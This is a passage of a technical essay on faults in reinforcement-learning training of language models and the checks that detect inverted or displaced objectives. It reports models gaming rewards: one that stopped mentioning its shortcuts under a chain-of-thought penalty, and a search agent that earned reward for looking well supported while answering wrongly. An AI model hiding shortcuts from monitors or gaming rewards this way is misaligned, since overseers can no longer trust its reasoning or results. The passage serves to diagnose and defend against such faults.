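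The number of shortcuts that the model admitted to may have fallen by only about 10%, not 61%. This estimate assumes that the 26% rise is a rise in shortcuts, so that 100 at the start became 126 at the end. The silent ones then rose from 11 to 46, and the acknowledged ones fell from 89 to 80. If that assumption is roughly right, the model wrote much less about its shortcuts but still mentioned most of them.

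A policy can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not writing about it. Only giving up the shortcut risks lowering its reward on the task. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. But the comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts. Models often find more shortcuts as reinforcement learning goes on, so the rise might have happened anyway.

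Google wanted the model to avoid shortcuts, but the penalty covered the wrong text, so training partly taught the model to avoid mentioning them. This displaced the objective without inverting it. The penalty had the correct sign, since a reversed penalty would have rewarded the model for writing about shortcuts, and mentions should have increased.

*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* offers a way to predict such effects by classifying a reward on the reasoning as "aligned" with the task, "orthogonal" to it, or "in conflict" with it. Its example of conflict is a penalty on long reasoning when the model has to track a series of coin flips. The model needs its notes to get the answer, so it abbreviates them until a reader can no longer be sure what they mean. Google's accident looks like a conflict, because the task could reward a shortcut while the penalty discouraged the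 model from writing it down.

A model's control over its reasoning may affect how easily it falls silent. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini models, even the weaker ones, have more of this control than OpenAI's. The same accident might therefore have had a smaller effect at another company, though controlling reasoning on request is different from acquiring a habit in training.

This fault also makes one method of finding other faults unreliable. A team that counted mentions of shortcuts would have seen the count fall and might have concluded that the penalty was working. In the story-reading case, by contrast, the policy became no harder to check, because anyone with the full story could still grade its answers.

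### Bugs that weakened the model and kept the goal

The two bugs in OpenRLHF's supervised fine-tuning did not give a model a new goal. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* traces the larger one to DeepSpeed, which OpenRLHF and several other libraries depend on. To save memory, DeepSpeed can process a batch of examples in several small portions, add up the gradients and pass the total to an optimiser that runs on the CPU. The line that copied the gradients to the optimiser was inside a branch that ran only for the first portion. With eight portions, the optimiser would have received the gradients from only one.

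The order of examples within a batch is presumably random, so the gradient from the first portion has the same average direction as the gradient from the whole batch, but is noisier. Losing the rest of the batch therefore resembles training on much smaller batches. A missing minus sign in the same place would have reversed every update, and the model would have collapsed, as models do under gradient ascent.

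The smaller bug is in how OpenRLHF averages the loss. It averages within each portion of a batch and then averages the results, so every portion counts equally however many tokens it contains. If one portion has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second. The calculation came from pretraining code, where every portion has the same number of tokens, so the result is the same as averaging over all the tokens at once. It became wrong when programmers reused it for answers of different lengths. The bug shifts the objective by giving extra weight to text from portions with few tokens, but every answer still pushes the model towards imitating it.

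Correcting both bugs raised the mathematics model's average from 48.3 to 54.0, and most of the gain came from fixing the optimiser. Research groups had used the weakened models as baselines for new methods that mix example answers with reinforcement learning, instead of following the ordinary sequence of supervised training and then reinforcement learning. The new methods ran on a library that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser bug affected only the baselines. With the supervised stage working, the ordinary sequence averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best published alternative. With Llama-3.1-8B the gap was much wider, at 43.7 to 21.5.

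Badly chosen settings also lowered scores. One group had used a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large, and a correct program with those settings averaged 48.3, the same as the program with both bugs. The score alone therefore can't show whether a model was trained with a silent bug or with bad settings. Researchers had also reported that Llama-3.1-8B couldn't follow the full instructions used with Qwen, and had given it simpler ones. After correct training it followed the full instructions without difficulty, so the earlier failure apparently came from undertraining rather than a limit of the model.

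In the training curves, the optimiser bug shifted the average loss and made the gradients look unusually small, and the averaging bug made the loss fluctuate. Someone looking at a single run would have had no reason to call any of this abnormal, because it stood out only when compared with the curves of an independent program doing the same job.

### A reward that worked exactly as written

In Verma's run, reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The model's objective was displaced, but not by a bug. The model was an agent that ran web-style searches before answering a question, and its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The main part was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer matched the reference. The others were a bonus if the words of the answer appeared in the passages the model had found, and penalties for making many searches, repeating searches and writing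 malformed commands.

The agent's accuracy at first rose along with its reward, and at step 500 its answers matched the reference exactly 26.8% of the time, on average. By step 1,000 the reward had risen to about 0.50 and about 88% of answers looked well supported, but exact matches had dropped to 19.9%. At step 1,302 the output degenerated into overlong text. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the output collapsed again at step 1,416.

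The code summed the reward terms correctly, but each term was applied independently, so a wrong answer could still receive the bonus for looking well supported and avoid all the deductions. Looking like a careful researcher was easier than being right, and the policy drifted toward that appearance until its text became incoherent. The run passed through a displaced objective before it collapsed, much as a run with a reversed reward and no KL penalty might pass through a fluent inverted phase. Someone who saw only the last checkpoint would have classified the run as a collapse and missed the cause.

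Verma solved the problem by making the other parts depend on the answer:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (the other four parts)

where σ is the logistic function. If the answer is completely wrong, F1 is zero and the other parts count for nothing. If it is completely right, they count at 73% of their usual weight. According to Verma, the gaming stopped. The formula also spares wrong answers the deductions for wasteful searching, which is a curious side effect, though a wrong answer earns so little that this may not matter. Removing the extra parts altogether was no solution. A run with F1 as its only reward flooded the search tool with queries and collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600.

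The masking bug in the same book is a real defect. When developers fine-tune a model on conversations, they use a mask to select which tokens count towards the loss, so that the model learns to write the assistant's turns and not the user's. Hugging Face's TRL library finds the assistant's turns by looking for markers in the chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into a single text. The template for the Qwen3.5 models has no such markers. Some versions of TRL stop with an error, but others return an empty mask and continue training with no tokens counting towards the loss. Verma warns that the loss curve can still look plausible.

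It is unclear whose defect this is, because each program does what its developers intended and the fault occurs only when someone uses the programs together. Members of the public offered to add the markers, but the Qwen team declined because it considers masking the framework's job.

Switching the mask off has a different outcome. The model then trains on every token, including web pages and the results of its own searches, and can learn to invent search results instead of waiting for them. That is a displaced objective, produced by the same option that in its other position teaches the model nothing. The book describes some further faults that fall on either side of the line between bad code and bad design:

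| Fault | Defect or design | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TRL multiplies each response's advantage by its number of tokens when it combines a sequence-level method with the default loss setting | Code defect | Right direction, but a 1,000-token response pushes ten times as hard as a 100-token one |
| Preference pairs set a whole successful attempt against a whole failed one | Design | Intended goal learned less well, because a failed attempt usually contains mostly good steps |
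| The reward checks that an agent submitted a form but not what it entered | Design | Displaced objective, with forms submitted full of wrong values |
| The server expects commands in a different format from the one used in training | Code or configuration defect after training | Model intact, but every command fails |

Multiplying by the number of tokens can't reverse the objective, because that number is never negative. The preference pairs come closer to a reversal, since they label many correct steps as rejected. But the same steps also occur in successful attempts, where they count as preferred, so most of the wrong labels should cancel out. Verma estimates that the mislabeling lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. The last row shows why it helps to check the surrounding software before diagnosing a collapse, since the trained model may be working perfectly.

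### Easier ways to earn the reward

In each case of a displaced objective, the policy could earn reward in more than one way, and the intended way was blocked or harder than another. Without the story, the policy could not work out the right answer, but it could still sound convincing. Google's model could keep using its shortcuts and stop mentioning them. Verma's agent could collect points for good habits without doing the work needed to be right. A sign error instead penalizes the intended behaviour itself, so training pushes the policy away from it even if no easier substitute exists.

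A displaced objective often keeps part of the intended behaviour, because that behaviour is still rewarded or at least not penalized. Verma's agent was still right about a fifth of the time at step 1,000, and the story-reading policy was right at the rate expected by chance. Performance can fall further under an inverted objective, which penalizes the intended behaviour. In the Python experiments, even the weakly reversed verifier destroyed nearly all of a model's ability to program.

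A displaced objective can do more harm than an inverted one if it goes undetected for longer. A café chain would shut down a model that insults every customer within a morning. But a model that argues fluently for wrong answers can go unnoticed through a research project, peer review and a conference, and other papers can then cite its behaviour as a natural result of RLHF.

### Which faults reach the public

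None of these faults reversed a sign, so none is a second case like OpenAI's 2019 error. They are also weak evidence of how often each outcome occurs, because each came to light through particular circumstances. Outsiders could find the missing story and the DeepSpeed bug because the code was public and they happened to be rerunning it. Even so, the DeepSpeed bug stayed in the library from September 2024 until 2026, and the reviewers of the story-reading experiment held back their results for months after first contacting Wen. Google's figures come from an old experimental run that the company chose to analyse and publish. Verma writes that the field's published record necessarily consists of the small fraction of runs that worked.

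Displaced objectives are probably overrepresented among reported faults compared with inverted ones, because developers can fix an obvious reversal without reporting it. A displaced objective, or a model that is merely weaker than it should be, can pass for an ordinary result until somebody tries to reproduce it. There is also an opposite bias, because people may be keener to report a fluent model that does the exact opposite of what its developers wanted than a misplaced mask. The first bias seems stronger because most training code is private, but nobody has the records needed to measure either.

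## Which checks catch an inverted objective

Developers usually monitor a training run by plotting the reward, the KL divergence, the policy's entropy and the length of its responses. A collapse disturbs most of these curves, but an inverted objective can leave them all looking normal, so catching one requires a check designed to detect a sign error.

### What the dashboard shows

The café chain's model can send a kind reply, a cruel one or word salad. With β at 0.5, a dashboard would show these values for the best policy in each case:

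| Reading | Correct signs | Only the score reversed | Score and penalty reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average logged score at the start | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Average logged score at the end | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| KL divergence at the end | 0.60 | 0.61 | 4.61 |
| Entropy at the end | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| What customers receive | Kind replies | Cruel replies | Word salad |

The code logs the same reversed score it trains on, so the logged score rises even though the objective is inverted. Checking length and fluency doesn't catch the bug either, since a cruel reply can be as long and as grammatical as a kind one.

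An inverted objective is hard to see in the logged score only if the sign changes before the code logs it. If the mistake is in the advantage or the loss, the log still holds the correct score, and anyone watching would notice its average fall from 0.01 to −0.96. Swapped labels and a negative factor on the score are harder to spot because they change the sign before logging.

The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't expose swapped labels, because those pairs normally come from the same file and have the same swapped columns. It does expose a lost minus sign in the reward model's loss, because the labels are correct but the model learns to score the rejected response higher, so accuracy drops well below 50%.

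A developer who knows the model's usual score could catch a reversed verifier before the first update by checking the average reward. If the policy solves 30% of the problems before training, a working verifier logs an average reward of 0.30 and a reversed one logs 0.70. This check doesn't work for a reward model whose scores the code has rescaled to average zero, because reversing them leaves the average at zero.

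*Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in a pendulum simulator where the best possible total reward is 0. When the researchers replaced every reward with zero, the log showed a perfect total, but the trained policies' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639. The researchers also tested a common safeguard, which requires the learning curve to improve by a minimum amount. Across four tasks, it caught only 33% to 48% of the runs in which every value of one kind was wrong. None of the planted faults flipped a sign.

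### Detectors that watch the curves

*Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much software can detect from such curves. Its benchmark, RFT-FaultBench, contains 779 short training runs on an arithmetic task. Eleven are healthy. The other 768 each contain one of 16 types of deliberately planted fault, 320 in an easy version with an obvious effect and 448 in a hard version with a weaker one.

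The 16 types fall into five families:

- **Reward:** scores that are inflated, scores that vanish, and a policy that exploits flaws in the reward.
- **Generation:** responses that are empty, repetitive, too short or too long.
- **Optimisation:** runaway divergence, frozen updates, and entropy that falls too fast.
- **Credit:** wrong value estimates, unstable advantages, and delayed rewards credited to the wrong step.
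- **Tools and environment:** failed tool calls, corrupted observations, and episodes that end wrongly.

The detector RFT-FM first learns from healthy runs how the reward, divergence, entropy and other signals normally develop. It adds up a new run's deviations into a severity score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A second stage compares the pattern of deviations over time with those of known faults and identifies the most likely type. In the third stage, a language model proposes new settings, and training is rerun with them.

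| Measure | Easy faults | Hard faults |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Recall (share of faulty runs that raised an alarm) | 78.8% | 58.7% |
| Detection F1 (combines precision and recall) | 88.0% | 73.9% |
| F1 for naming the fault type | 85.5% | 42.2% |

The third stage "mitigated" 46% of the faults it was tried on, meaning that it lowered their severity score by any amount, however small. In the median case, severity rose by 6%, and for reward faults it rose by 63%.

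RFT-FM's detection F1 is less impressive than it looks, because there are so few healthy runs that an alarm that went off every time would score more than 98% on either set. Recall is more informative, and it implies that RFT-FM missed 68 easy faults and 185 hard ones. The precision figures are consistent with one false alarm among the 11 healthy runs, but 11 runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. TranAD, a general-purpose anomaly detector, had a higher average F1 over the five families than RFT-FM on the easy faults (86.6% against 80.7%) and a slightly lower one on the hard faults.

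None of the 16 types is an inverted reward. The nearest is the policy that exploits the reward, which has a displaced objective. The omission matters because the benchmark could hardly include any fault that leaves the curves looking normal. After each faulty run, a program checked whether the curves showed the fault's expected signature, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the runs that passed, which is a sensible way to make sure each fault took effect.

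The scores therefore describe faults selected for being visible, and RFT-FM still missed two in five of the hard ones. For a reversed reward-model score, recall should be close to the false-alarm rate. A reversed verifier might set off the alarm somewhat more often because of its unusual starting level. Even then, the third stage changes settings, which can't remove a stray minus sign from the code. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that different causes can produce similar changes in reward or entropy, so an alarm doesn't show which component to repair.

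### Rules learned from healthy programs

TrainCheck examines what the program does in each training step rather than the training curves. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which was designed with a bug in mind from the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model. Each processor held a copy of certain small layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. A faulty routine limited the size of the gradients on the first processor only, so the copies drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers took ten days to notice.

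TrainCheck works in four steps:

1. It runs correct example programs and records their function calls and every change to the model and the optimiser.
2. It proposes rules from five templates. Two values must stay equal, one event must happen during another, functions must run in a certain order, a function's inputs must match or differ between calls, or its output must have certain properties.
3. It tests each rule against the records and looks for the condition under which the rule holds. In BLOOM's case, weights must match across processors only if the layer isn't split between them. It discards any rule for which it finds no such condition.
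4. It checks a selection of the rules while a new program trains.

TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 reproduced real-world silent errors within one training step of the fault's first effect. Monitors of loss, accuracy and gradient size caught only two of the 20, both in models that had stopped learning. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs. When its rules came from five or six example programs, fewer than 2% of them raised false alarms, and the checks usually slowed training by less than 2%.

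A consistent sign error should break none of these rules. The faulty program calls the same functions in the same order and changes the parameters at every step, and every processor receives the same wrong update. TrainCheck also stores each array only as a hash, a short code that shows whether two arrays are equal but not whether their values are positive or negative. Deleting a minus sign removes an operation that a rule learned from an earlier version of the program might require, but TrainCheck skips PyTorch's low-level internal functions to save time, and negation is probably among them. A sign error on only one processor would be detectable, because the copies of the model would stop matching at once.

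Newer tools have similar limitations. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) assumes a model's logical specification is correct and checks that the version spread over many processors is equivalent to it. If the specification contains the sign error, an equivalent parallel version contains it too, so the check passes.

Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, offers 18 quick checks that need only a model and one batch of data. On 191 models from families not used to develop the tool, the checks found 78% of planted bugs, while a monitor of training curves found 48%. One check tests whether the loss falls when the model trains repeatedly on the same batch. A reversed loss passes, because the optimiser lowers whatever number it receives. Another check compares an untrained classifier's loss with the value expected from guessing (about 2.3 for ten classes). A reversed loss would start at about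 −2.3 and trigger a warning. GRPO has no equivalent check, because the advantages in each group cancel, so the loss normally starts at zero with either sign.

Amazon's *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what a sign check needs, because it compares each part of a run with a reference that the code under test did not produce. It found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, in three training frameworks and five models. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the system's checks for stable training. In one of these runs, the loading code had transposed part of the model's weights. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but still fell.

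Plumbline recomputes the ordinary supervised loss independently, so it should catch a reversed one. Its published checks don't cover rewards, but its use of mutation testing would carry over well. Where a check's tolerance could hide a fault, Plumbline plants that fault in a copy of the input and accepts the check only if it catches the fault. A team could likewise reverse its reward on purpose and confirm that a check catches the reversal.

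### Twenty pairs of known order

Suppose someone at the café chain writes 20 pairs of replies by hand, each with one reply that is plainly better, and scores them all with the reward model. If the model ranks such pairs correctly 80% of the time, it should get about 16 right. The chance that it gets 10 or fewer is

Σ (k = 0 to 10) C(20, k) · 0.8^k · 0.2^(20−k) ≈ 0.0026

or about 0.3%. C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k pairs it gets right. A reversed copy of the same model should get about 4 right, and its chance of getting more than 10 is 0.06%.

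The two explanations can also be compared directly, since a correct ranking is four times as likely from the working model as from the reversed one, and a wrong ranking is a quarter as likely. A result of 16 right and 4 wrong therefore favours the working model by 4 to the power of 12, or about 17 million to one. A result of 12 right and 8 wrong still favours it by 256 to one.

The test is weaker for a less accurate reward model:

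| Pairs ranked correctly in the long run | Chance of 10 or fewer right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | under 0.001% |
| 80% | 0.3% |
| 69% | 6% |
| 63% | 17% |
| 50% (no knowledge of the goal) | 59% |
| 20% (an 80% model, reversed) | 99.9% |

The 69% and 63% rows match the validation accuracy of the larger and smaller reward models in Hugging Face's summarisation project. At 63%, about 100 pairs are needed to reduce the chance of misjudging the sign to 0.5%. Choosing easier pairs takes less work than adding more. An obvious insult beside an obvious kindness is ideal, because the test only has to find the sign, not measure the model's judgement. The calculation also assumes independent errors, so 20 variations on one complaint about cold coffee would count for much less than 20 different complaints.

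The test pairs have to cover the subject the policy will train on. After training on swapped medical labels, Puri and Prakash's Llama reward model preferred the harmful answer in 99% of medical pairs but only 55% of relationship pairs. On twenty relationship pairs, it would have gotten about 9 right, which looks more like guessing than reversal. On twenty pairs from their other test, which covered general opinions, it would have gotten about 17 right and passed. A general benchmark would have been little better at catching the inversion, since the inverted models lost only about five points on RewardBench 2.

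The test should compare the scores of the actual texts. If the trusted pairs pass through the same loading code as the training data, and that code swaps the columns, it may also swap the test's answers, and the test would pass despite the bug.

Checking a verifier's sign takes even fewer examples, because a verifier should make no mistakes on simple ones. One right answer and one wrong answer are enough. An empty response is a useful third test, because code that reverses the verifier's output can give full reward for no answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends stress-testing verifiers before training and lists realistic bugs, such as accepting the first number in a response or treating printed text as proof that a program works.

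These checks test only the code that runs before the reward model outputs a score. Even if the model ranks all 20 pairs correctly, training can still produce a cruel policy if a later line flips the sign of the score, the advantage or the loss.

Displaced objectives can also pass. If the better reply in each pair is also the longer one, a reward model that measures only length gets a perfect score. Pairs in which the better reply is shorter would expose it, but someone has to suspect length before they think to build them. A similar test would probably have helped catch the judge that never received the story it was supposed to read. Given equally persuasive arguments for the right and wrong answers, it should have chosen the right one only about half the time.

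### One step through the training code

To check the later lines of code, a team can send a known good response and a known bad one through the whole pipeline. The team records the log probability of each, gives both to the training code as if the policy had just written them, and lets the code score them and make one small update. The update should raise the log probability of the good response relative to that of the bad one. The difference between the two is a better measure than either log probability alone, because training on one response also shifts the probability of similar ones.

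Checking how a training update affects response pairs catches swapped labels, a negative factor on the score, a reversed advantage and a missing minus sign in the policy loss, whichever file the mistake is in. In DPO it also catches a negative β. The update must be large enough to measure, and if the learning-rate schedule starts at zero, the first step changes nothing. Using a dozen varied pairs makes a chance result less likely.

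A reversed KL penalty passes this test, because the penalty is zero at the start. To test the penalty, the team can start from a copy of the policy that has already drifted, give every response the same score, and run a few updates on fresh samples. The divergence should fall. It rises if the penalty is reversed, and it should show no steady trend if the estimator k1 is misused as a loss.

Neither test covers behaviour that appears only later in a run, such as a controller driving β the wrong way. They can also miss a bug that depends on the input. For example, short test replies won't trigger a bug that reverses the score only for replies over 200 words.

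A "step ledger" can check for some of these faults continuously. The researchers who zeroed the pendulum's rewards kept one record of what the environment sent and another of what the trainer received. Comparing the two records caught all 585 faulty runs in which they used it, on three tasks, and added a median of 3% to training time on the pendulum. An RLHF pipeline could similarly compare the reward model's raw score with the number the trainer uses, after allowing for intended steps such as rescaling. But the comparison can't reveal a fault that occurs before both records are made. For example, if the reward model learned from swapped labels, both records would contain the same wrong score.

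### An evaluation that shares no code with the reward

Testing the trained policy's behaviour can catch an inverted objective wherever in the code the sign was lost. A team can save the original model's replies to a fixed set of prompts and regularly ask people, or a separate language model, whether the current policy's replies are better or worse. If the objective is inverted, the current policy should soon start losing most of the comparisons.

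The evaluation has to be separate from the code and configuration that set the training objective. If a mathematics team measures accuracy with the same reversed verifier that supplies the reward, measured accuracy will rise as the model gets worse. The same problem arises if a judge reads its instructions from the reward's configuration file, or if a test set passes through the same column-swapping loader.

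In a guide to symptoms, Verma advises checking the reward's components and auditing the model's behaviour when the reward rises but the evaluation score falls. The cause in Verma's own case was a badly designed reward, but an inverted one would produce the same pattern. An independent evaluation can therefore catch either fault, provided it measures what the developers wanted, but they would need to investigate further to tell which fault they had.

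Small faults are harder to catch this way. In the simulator experiments, 728 faulty runs passed both tests of their learning curves, and 723 of those also scored within the normal range or better on a clean copy of the environment. Most of those faults had changed the policy's weights without making it measurably worse. An inverted objective should be much easier to see because it does make the policy worse.

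The evaluation also has to run during training. A good test at the end would not have helped the GPT-2 team discover its bug before the next morning. An automatic rule that stops the run when the policy loses, say, 15 of 20 comparisons with the original model could have stopped it while the team slept.

### Reading samples during the run

Anyone who reads an insulting café model's replies will notice the problem. If 30% of the replies are rude, a random sample of ten will include at least one rude reply 97% of the time. Reading ten replies takes a minute or two and catches inversion, collapse and many displaced objectives.

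Current developers report finding training faults by reading the model's attempts at tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) calls the policy "the most thorough auditor" of its training environments and reports that many classes of fault first showed up in the policy's attempts rather than in code review. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using language models as judges for part of this reading. The judges examined groups of attempts at programming tasks, looking for nearly identical answers with different grades and for groups in which nothing passed because the grader was broken. A fully reversed grader would still grade identical answers alike, so the first search would miss it, but a judge that understood the task should notice sound programs failing and broken ones passing.

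People who read a model's samples can catch an inverted objective only if they can recognise the bad output. Rude replies and explicit text are easy to recognise, but spotting the wrong dose of a medicine in a fluent answer takes an expert, and judging an argument about a long story takes someone who has read the story. The samples also have to come from the right prompts, since a model that is cruel only in long replies looks fine in a sample of short ones. Finally, someone has to be watching during training and able to stop the run, which is why the GPT-2 team proposed an Andon cord that would let any labeler halt training.

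### A second implementation

The easiest second implementation to get is often the previous version of the code. The GPT-2 team could have caught the reversed sign immediately after its refactor by running the old and new versions for one step with the same data and random seed, then comparing every score, advantage and update. Rounding can prevent an exact match, but the differences are too small to turn 0.8 into −0.8. The comparison fails if the old code already had the bug or if the new code is meant to behave differently.

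A separately written program can catch older mistakes. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) fine-tuned the same small model on medical questions with PyTorch and with a framework that shared no code with it. Comparing the two versions exposed 17 faults. The most damaging was a mistake in how one version formatted the training text, which affected the loss about 500 times as much as the arithmetic errors did. After they fixed the faults, the two versions' losses on held-out text differed by 0.13% on average.

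Running the second version took about as much compute as running the first, but Tran and Dang recommend starting with two comparisons that take much less: the untrained model's loss in both programs, and the exact tokens each program produces for a few records. For a reward pipeline, the equivalent would be comparing the score, advantage and gradient for a few fixed responses.

Checking the code against a written specification can serve the same purpose. *Evaluation Blindness* reports that a contributor found the faulty KL correction in the TRL library by comparing the code with DeepSeek-V3's specification, although the curves had shown no sign of a problem.

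Separately written programs can still share a mistake. Tran and Dang cite a 1986 experiment in which independent programmers made correlated errors, and a shared specification makes this more likely. Two teams that both copied the GPT-2 paper's reward-model formula, which is missing a minus sign, would get programs whose outputs matched but ranked the wrong answers higher.
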